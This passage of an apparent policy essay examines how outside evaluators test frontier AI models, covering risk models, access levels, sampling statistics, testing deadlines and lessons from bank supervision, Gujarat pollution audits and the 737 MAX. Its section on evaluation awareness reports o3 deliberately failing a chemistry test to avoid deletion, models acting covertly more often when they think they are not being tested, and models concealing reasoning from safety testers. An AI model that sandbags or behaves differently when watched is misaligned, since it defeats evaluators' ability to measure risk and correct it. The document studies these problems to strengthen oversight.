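*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects recommendations from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman wanted the designation of covered models to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as AI's ability to speed up AI research on its own. O'Brien wanted it to include models that companies intend to use only internally. The order counts its 30-day period back from the date a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so the period can't be calculated for a model that is never shared with them.

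DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA hoped for much broader access to AI models (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Broader access alone wouldn't fill these gaps, because the NSA could test every model in the country and still measure only hacking. CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers, but its agreements with developers include no public threshold.

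### The case for one shared risk model

Evaluators and developers could agree on a single risk model and apply it to every company. The main advantage is that results would be comparable. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If each manufacturer could choose its own limit and its own definition of failure, passengers would learn little from hearing that every aircraft had passed. Anterola and colleagues add that a company with weaker or vaguer thresholds pressures its competitors to relax theirs. They propose a common minimum, which companies could exceed.

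A shared risk model can also make mistakes easier to find. Anterola and colleagues suggest that extra safeguards should apply once an AI model can finish "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the standard method they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that finishes one run in 20 on average would trigger the safeguards in 40 per cent of ten-run reviews and 99 per cent of 100-run reviews. Because the proposal is public, anyone who knows some statistics can spot this problem and suggest a better rule.

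Still, comparable results can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose three AI models would cause two, five and nine extra incidents, but the shared risk model misses half of them. Its estimates would be one, 2.5 and 4.5, which rank the AI models correctly, but if the limit were three incidents, the second would wrongly pass. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a wrong number in a risk model than a danger missing from it, and with only one risk model they would have no other to compare it with.

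Evaluators and developers can get most of the benefits of joint review by sharing measurements and keeping their judgments separate. They could agree on the tests, number of runs and units of harm, which would make their scores comparable. Each side would still decide for itself which attackers to include, what baseline to use and how to estimate the chance of harm from a score.

### Writing two risk models

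The evaluator should therefore write its own risk model before it sees the developer's. The developer would first tell the evaluator who will be able to use the AI model and with what safeguards, because nobody can estimate the risk without those facts. The evaluator would then choose the harms, attackers, baseline and limit, and file a dated copy. The two sides would exchange risk models only after that. Either side could revise its risk model, but they would publish the original versions, any revisions and a list of the remaining differences.

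SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on small companies is a partial precedent. Its experts made their first estimates alone, discussed them at a workshop and then made a second set. Independent first estimates help because people who have seen a confident answer tend to stay close to it.

In the invented example, the developer's model would predict one extra incident and the evaluator's would predict five. The published comparison would show that the trained teams accounted for the whole difference, so officials would know what to investigate. If they found that these teams made only four attempts a year instead of 20, the total would fall to 1.8 extra incidents, and the developer's verdict would be right even though its reasoning had left out a real danger.

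The obvious objection is that SaferAI's method takes experts weeks or months for a single scenario, while the American framework allows at most 30 days. An evaluator would have to prepare its scenarios and baselines in advance and add only the new model's results during the review. Even then, a small body like CAISI might be able to cover only two or three dangers properly and have to leave others to someone else.

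Details that could help somebody make a weapon would go in a classified annex. The two sides could still publish the types of attacker, the baseline, the limit and the final estimates.

The two models would not be completely independent either. Government evaluators have read the developers' safety policies, use many of the same benchmarks and often consult the same experts. A government's model could also be worse than the company's. An administration could assume far too many attackers in order to punish a developer, or too few in order to help it. If both models were public, outsiders could question those assumptions. Bank supervisors face a related problem with the internal models that banks use to calculate their own risks.

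The EU's AI Office is in a good position to try this because developers already have to send it the results of their risk modelling. But its staff would need to finish their own risk model before reading the developer's.

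## Whether evaluators can check what they are given

An evaluator with its own risk model still needs test results to put into it. The developer usually supplies the AI model and the documents and sets the timetable, so the evaluator may be unable to tell whether one of the developer's claims is false.

### What each kind of access can verify

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three kinds. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access lets them fine-tune the model on their own examples, see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and observe some of its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's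 internal workings and change them during a test.

Each kind of access, and the developer's records, can support different claims:

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it can test | What it must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the release version | The safeguards stop most harmful requests | What the model could do without them |
| A version with fewer safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | That this version is otherwise the same model |
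| Fine-tuning | A little further training wouldn't bring out a dangerous ability | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Activations and weights (the numbers the model learned in training) | The model isn't treating the test as a test | How training produced its behaviour |
| Training data and records | The company removed dangerous material before training | That the records are complete |

An evaluator may need to test the same model both with and without its safeguards. Before the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio tested its biological abilities with OpenAI's content filters switched off, so those tests couldn't measure how well the filters worked. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests in a later test with the safeguards on, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

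Documents let evaluators check claims that questioning can't settle. METR, for example, could ask Anthropic how it had trained its models, and so found out that training might have affected their written reasoning. The least a company can provide is a yes-or-no assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. METR had to trust that OpenAI had looked for contradictions.

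The researchers combine these elements into three access levels. The first offers black-box access and minimal information, the second grey-box access and substantial information, and the third white-box access and comprehensive information. They consider the first level the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. They think companies could already offer the second, and that it suits a model with a big jump in capabilities. All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days.

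A January 2026 paper found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, little information they could verify, and days rather than weeks to do their work. No outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The paper relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements, and it predates Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator could question a model for a month and miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that someone able to examine its internal workings might find. And an evaluator with only a few days could make little use of thousands of pages of training records.

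### What a short test can miss

If a model does something dangerous in 10 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who runs ten attempts has a 35 per cent chance of missing it (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), while one who runs fifty has a 0.5 per cent chance.

An evaluator that has seen nothing dangerous needs to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual method is to find the rate, *p*, at which *n* harmless attempts in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

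*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Once *n* is more than about 20, the answer is close to 3/*n*. Fifty harmless attempts therefore rule out rates above about 6 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1 per cent. Even 0.1 per cent may be too high for a popular product. At that rate, a model that customers put in a similar situation 100,000 times a day would behave dangerously about 100 times a day.

Long tasks make large samples hard to collect. If each attempt takes ten hours and the evaluator can run 100 at once, six days allow 1,440 attempts, enough to rule out rates above about one in 480.

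The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator that runs ten tasks 100 times each has made 1,000 attempts but examined only ten situations. If one situation in 20 brings out the danger, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten tasks will reveal it, however often the evaluator repeats them.

### Why more attempts don't cure weak elicitation

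A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for poor elicitation. A model might be able to complete a task 30 per cent of the time with good tools but only 2 per cent of the time with the tools an evaluator has built. After 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would typically see 20 successes and estimate the rate at between 1 and 3 per cent. After 10,000 attempts, the estimated range would be narrower but still far below 30 per cent.

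SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol provides a real example, from a test concerning companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. The version with safeguards refused the task outright. A version that had no safeguards and had not learned to refuse set a new record, succeeding in the large majority of attempts, although the method it used was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal. An evaluator with only the first version could have recorded 300 failures and put the success rate below 1 per cent. That figure would have been fair for the safeguarded version but would have greatly understated what the underlying model could do.

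Evaluators can look for signs of weak elicitation by changing the tools the model uses. On a test of specialist biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68 per cent both with and without OpenAI's Codex software, which is some evidence that Codex made no difference on that test. Evaluators can also ask the developer for its best score on the same test and the settings it used. A higher score from the developer shows that the evaluator missed something. But both may have missed the same thing even if their scores match, especially if the developer didn't want to find out how dangerous its model could be.

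OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio kept control of its methods. This division is sensible because the evaluator can try the company's suggestions and then its own ideas, though it needs time for both.

### How long evaluators get

The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, also says an independent evaluation often needs at least that long. Actual tests have been much shorter. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues.

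SecureBio had even less time with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release, but SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its assessment, received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

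With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They often can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed because of faulty software. They also have less chance to correct a mistaken first impression, which CAISI's staff managed to do with ChatGPT Agent.

Developers have practical reasons for short tests. Somebody has to supervise the evaluators, a longer test can delay a release, and the model may change while the test is going on. The companies seem to have said little publicly about outside evaluators' deadlines. They have answered related complaints about their own testing and releases:

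- The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had raised concerns about monitoring during internal tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took safety reports seriously and had slowed some AI development.
- In November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

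Slower releases would help outside evaluators only if the companies gave them some of the extra time. The American framework's maximum of 30 days is about 21 business days, so a developer would have to give evaluators almost all of it to meet the standard.

Another government can also reduce an evaluator's testing time. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 Sol model with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats this from Politico, which cited unnamed sources, and the companies had not confirmed it. If the report is true, a British evaluator could lose access without upsetting the developer. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

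### Whether the tested version is the released one

Developers often keep training a model and changing its safeguards until shortly before release. Evaluators who start early may therefore test a different version from the one customers get, as UK AISI seems to have done at first with Mythos Preview. Waiting for the final version leaves less time for testing.

SecureBio received several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". It evidently relied on OpenAI for that description. Readers can't confirm the description from the published results, though this doesn't suggest that OpenAI got it wrong.

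An evaluator can repeat some harmless tasks after the release and compare the scores. This would reveal a big change but could easily miss a small one. If the tested version solved 60 of 100 tasks, chance alone could explain a later score anywhere from 47 to 73.

A better check would use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the code. The developer would give the evaluator the fingerprint of the version being evaluated and later publish the fingerprint of the released version. If the two differed, the evaluator would know that the weights had changed, though not whether the change mattered. Matching fingerprints wouldn't rule out changes to the filters, instructions and tools around the model. The evaluator would also need proof that the developer's computers were running the model with that fingerprint.

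### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used normally. It matters when the model behaves differently as a result. A model that is more honest when it suspects it is being tested could pass the test and then deceive its users.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. The researchers could tell otherwise because they could read its reasoning.

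Written reasoning may become less useful for this purpose. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it disclosed this belief in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. O'Brien takes these figures from Anthropic's system card. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but an evaluator who counted only the disclosures would greatly underestimate how often the model could have done so.

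Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Editing a model's reasoning could affect its behaviour in other ways, but the results in both directions are good evidence that awareness was partly responsible. The experiment required more than ordinary queries, because the researchers had to change the reasoning while the model was working.

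A more recent measurement, of Mythos Preview in 2026, required access to the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers used contrasting sets of prompts to find activation patterns associated with being in a test. They then looked for those patterns and used a second tool to translate activations into words. They found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model wrote down. These methods are imperfect, and a pattern may not mean exactly what researchers think it means. But if the figures are roughly right, someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed most of the cases.

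Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports both sets of figures and argues that outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from this access, but its reasoning is sound. Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. An outsider who can't do the same has to accept Anthropic's account of how large the increase was.

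A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information could help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it takes to be real, but in only 1 per cent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent, and more attempts will make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 10 per cent. An evaluator with access to activations could try to separate the tests the model recognised from those it didn't. If this worked, 100 attempts would include about 20 that the model took to be real, and it would misbehave in about two of them. That gives the right rate of 10 per cent, but with so few attempts the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, so the evaluator would also need a larger sample.

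Researchers disagree about how much tests can still show. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is watching. Axios' sources at OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations during safety tests, according to IBTimes UK. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue long-term goals beyond them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety. An evaluator can reasonably report that it found no deception if it also reports whether it could detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model didn't write it down.

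### What deeper access costs

The most serious risk is a leak. An evaluator who has a model without safeguards could misuse it or have it stolen. Detailed outputs can reveal parts of a model's design, and reports on its safeguards could help an attacker. Evaluators who work with several companies might also accidentally pass know-how between them.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods already used in other industries, including temporary accounts, staff screening, nondisclosure agreements and access limited to what each person needs. The model weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators run approved tests on them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) expresses more worry about remote testing, because hostile states might try to steal a model or interfere with it. Tlaie and Farrell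 preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that on-site evaluation is now possible for a small team.

Every additional team adds some risk of a leak. If each team had an independent one in 200 chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten teams would cause one that year would be about 5 per cent. A developer might therefore give two or three teams deep access and the rest only what they need for a particular test. One team could still check another's work.

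Government evaluators need secure rooms and staff with security clearances to use classified information about attackers. A developer's engineer without a clearance may be unable to enter the room or see the test, even if an early version of the model has broken down and only that engineer knows why. The developer can hardly get someone cleared during a week-long test, so the two sides need to choose people for clearance in advance.

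Thorough tests also take up staff on both sides. A developer that assigned four people to support an evaluator for 20 business days would use 80 days of staff time. If CAISI had the 40 staff its budget could cover, and a full review occupied eight of them for four weeks, it could run five reviews at once, but nobody would be left to develop new tests. A law that required longer tests without paying for more evaluators might therefore lead to fewer tests, or give inexperienced staff more time to run the old ones.

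### Testing without disclosure

Some technical methods let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study how to run rigorous evaluations when the model, data or test must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement describes planned research, so it does not show that the methods work for frontier models.

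OpenMined had already run a small pilot with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Each side kept its secret material on its own server and provided a fake version with the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program.
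2. Both sides reviewed the program and the rules for using it. They could also check a signed report from the hardware that the enclave was running the software they expected.
3. After both had approved, their servers sent the real model and test questions to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the authorised researcher and shut down, erasing what remained.

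The test used public stand-ins for the real material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test, although everyone was on the same call. At that rate, 50 different test programs would take more than 22 hours of meetings. That is manageable for a fixed set of questions but awkward for an investigator who wants to adapt each test to the last result.

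The pilot also left security problems unsolved. Frontier models need many processors working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. The researcher could see the model's design, which was harmless only because GPT-2 is public. Both sides had to trust the hardware and whoever ran the service that verified it.

Enclaves are most useful for keeping the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and stopping the evaluator from copying the developer's model. They could also help establish which version an evaluator tested, if the signed report included the model's fingerprint. But they can't make a weak test stronger or prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. CAISI and OpenMined could next repeat the pilot with a current frontier model, a secret set of questions and enough processors for a full evaluation, then check the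 model's fingerprint again on release day.

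## What banking, auditing and aviation show

An evaluator can learn from a well-run test what a model did, but not whether the developer's estimate of the risk is honest. Banks, factories and aircraft makers have long given officials assessments of their own risks, and researchers and investigators have compared some of those assessments with what happened later.

### Banks that modelled their own risk

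A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, banks had to hold the same share of capital against nearly every company loan, so they could earn more by lending to riskier firms without holding more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the requirement with their own risk models. The main input was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed and usually raised its shareholders' return.

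Supervisors did not take these models on trust. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe the German procedure:

1. The bank filed a plan listing its loan portfolios and when it would move each one to the new method, within five years at most.
2. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.
3. Supervisors examined the model and delayed approval until they were satisfied with it.
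4. Once they approved it, the whole portfolio moved permanently, so the bank couldn't pick out individual loans.
5. The bank checked the model against actual defaults every year and had to correct it if the two didn't match.

No AI developer has faced a review this demanding. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied, but they made about half the loans. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

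Because portfolios moved at different times, the researchers could make an unusually clean comparison. Suppose a company borrows from two banks. At one, the loan is in an approved portfolio, so the bank's estimate of the chance that the company will default within a year determines how much capital the bank must hold. At the other, the portfolio is still waiting for approval, so the estimate doesn't affect capital yet. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower in approved portfolios, although both banks were estimating the same thing and should have reached similar answers.

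The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated default rate for loans under the new method was 1.8 per cent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of them defaulted each year. For the same banks' other loans, the estimates were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

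Several details suggest this was more than bad luck. The underestimates were worse at banks short of capital, and for apparently safe borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as less risky, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent, so they probably knew more about the risk than they reported.

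Behn and colleagues are careful not to call this fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved, a change supervisors would have noticed. The bias was mostly in new loans. A bank could have produced it by leaving unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model. The bias could also have arisen innocently, since the bank with the most optimistic estimate is most likely to offer a company the best terms and win its business. The higher interest rates count against a wholly innocent explanation, but either way the banks had less capital than the rules intended.

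### Why the supervisors missed it

The researchers find that the evidence fits both explanations, that the supervisors were captured and that they were merely naive. Large banks clearly benefited, expanding their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept the old method. But supervisors had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, so each check covered too few loans to reveal a modest bias. They also didn't see the interest rates.

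AI evaluators could learn from both gaps. An institute that reviews each release separately may never notice that a developer's risk estimates are always slightly low, so it should keep every estimate and compare them across years and companies. It should also look for an equivalent of the interest rate, meaning something the company does for its own benefit that shows how risky it believes the model is. If a developer tells officials that a model is very unlikely to act against instructions but forbids its own engineers to leave the model running overnight, the officials should ask why.

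Supervisors could have written the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would have solved the problem. A bank that knows how a model works can change its lending to suit the model. A government's risk model for AI would have the same weakness if developers could train their products to score well on it.

### Many estimates of the same loan

American regulators could compare banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults, because banks that share a large loan each report their own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013 to measure how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate for that loan.

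One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median and another's 69 per cent above it. Random differences would have roughly cancelled out over thousands of loans. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower. The link was stronger for private companies, where less is publicly known and banks have more room for judgment.

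Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital reported low estimates of risk, and the same pattern appeared when they followed individual banks as their capital rose and fell. This makes it less likely that the banks with little capital simply had a more relaxed attitude to risk. Their estimates were also worse at explaining the interest they charged, which suggests that they left things they knew out of their reports.

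The method reveals only bias relative to other banks. If all 15 banks had been too optimistic, the median would have been too low and these data would not have shown it. Not every difference is strategic, either. In research published by the Federal Reserve, Firestone and Rezende found that nine banks' default estimates differed substantially, but that only a few banks consistently differed from the median in one direction. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace such differences to the banks' choice of models as well as to incentives and private information.

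A similar exercise in AI would cost little. Officials could give four teams the same model, test results and attack scenario, and ask each for the probability of serious harm. One team would come from the model's developer, two from rival developers and one from a government institute. Officials would learn little from a single exercise, because a rival has its own reason to make the model look dangerous. After ten exercises with different developers' models, they could see whether each company gave lower estimates for its own models than for others'.

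### A floor under the models

Supervisors later limited how much a bank could gain from its own model. In December 2017, the Basel Committee, the international group that writes these standards, agreed on an "output floor". A bank still runs its models, but it also calculates its total risk by the standard method, which uses fixed weights. The total used to set its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5 per cent of the standard total. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 per cent in 2025 and will reach the full level in 2030.

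The table applies the full floor to the German loans and shows the capital needed for each €100 of unsecured lending. The standard method would require €8, so the floor is €5.80. The floor applies to a bank's total, so the last column assumes a bank that made only one kind of loan.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults | Capital using the bank's estimate and the floor |
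|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 | €5.80 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 | €6.70 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 | €13.50 |

The floor would have corrected most of the error for the supposedly safest loans, where the banks' claims were most extreme. It would have done nothing in the third row, where the estimates were also much too low but still produced a figure above €5.80. A floor therefore protects against very optimistic models but not moderately optimistic ones. It also makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than it needs.

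An AI floor could be a set of safeguards that a developer's own risk assessment can add to but not remove. For example, every model above a certain level of hacking ability might need an outside test and monitoring for misuse, even if the developer calculated that the danger was negligible. Choosing the standard measure would be difficult. Basel's fixed weights were crude, but supervisors had used similar ones for decades, and AI has no measure with a comparable record.

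### Checking a forecast without a catastrophe

Banks' risk estimates can also be checked against outcomes far more easily than estimates of AI catastrophe. If a bank predicts that 1 per cent of 5,000 borrowers will default and 100 do so instead of 50, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at one in 1,000, but the true risk could be one in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 per cent at the lower risk and 90 per cent at the higher one, so ten such years would hardly help anyone decide which figure is right.

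Evaluators can still test a developer's forecasts of smaller and more frequent events. Before a release, the company could predict how many jailbreaks outsiders will report in six months, how often its monitors will miss a planted attack, and how many times its agents will exceed their permissions. A company that is repeatedly too optimistic about these is probably too optimistic about rarer dangers, though it could be good at predicting jailbreaks and bad at predicting sabotage. The German case also suggests that plentiful data aren't enough to correct bias. Supervisors had tens of thousands of loans to examine, yet the bias lasted throughout the five years of the study.

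### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make an assessor more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

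The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

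Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
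- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

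To measure how much auditors concealed in their ordinary reports, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

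Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives rather than from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Better information had an effect because the board could act on it. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

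### Which change mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, central payment would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and so would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

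There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus is the most likely explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

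Gujarat's board later changed its rules for the whole state. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that in 2012 the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and that it introduced them in January 2015. 3ie's list doesn't include the bonus, which has the best separate evidence. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose a friendly or hostile one either.

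### What an AI back-check would need

AI developers already choose some of their assessors and sometimes pay them, so the Gujarat experiment is directly relevant. Its back-checks are the easiest part to copy. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of a second visit, an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one such visit. A government institute could repeat a random fifth of an assessor's tests without telling the assessor in advance which ones. The developer would have to preserve the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings, for the institute to test.

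However, the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so their visits could reveal invented readings but not faults in the standard instruments. This hardly mattered for boiler smoke, because the instruments were good. In AI, weak tests are probably a bigger problem than invented scores. Paying assessors for matching a back-check could also discourage them from trying better methods. Some back-checks should therefore use different methods, and no assessor should lose money for finding a danger that the second team missed.

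Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps as few assessors able to examine them thoroughly. If only four assessors are qualified and two already work for the developer, random assignment offers little protection. A common fund and back-checks would still work with so few assessors, but random assignment would become more useful as their number grew.

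### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation officials rely on the manufacturer more openly than the Gujarat board relied on its auditors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets some Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. In the years of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

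The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed the nose too high, the software moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated the software on two new aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

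In Boeing's original design, the software worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. By then the FAA had left most of the detailed approval to Boeing's authorised employees. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but key people elsewhere in the agency didn't. They included the group that decided what pilots had to learn, which agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots.

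The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It concluded that the FAA had known something about the software, but that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the whole system could do. The panel thought the FAA had been too little involved to assess the software independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

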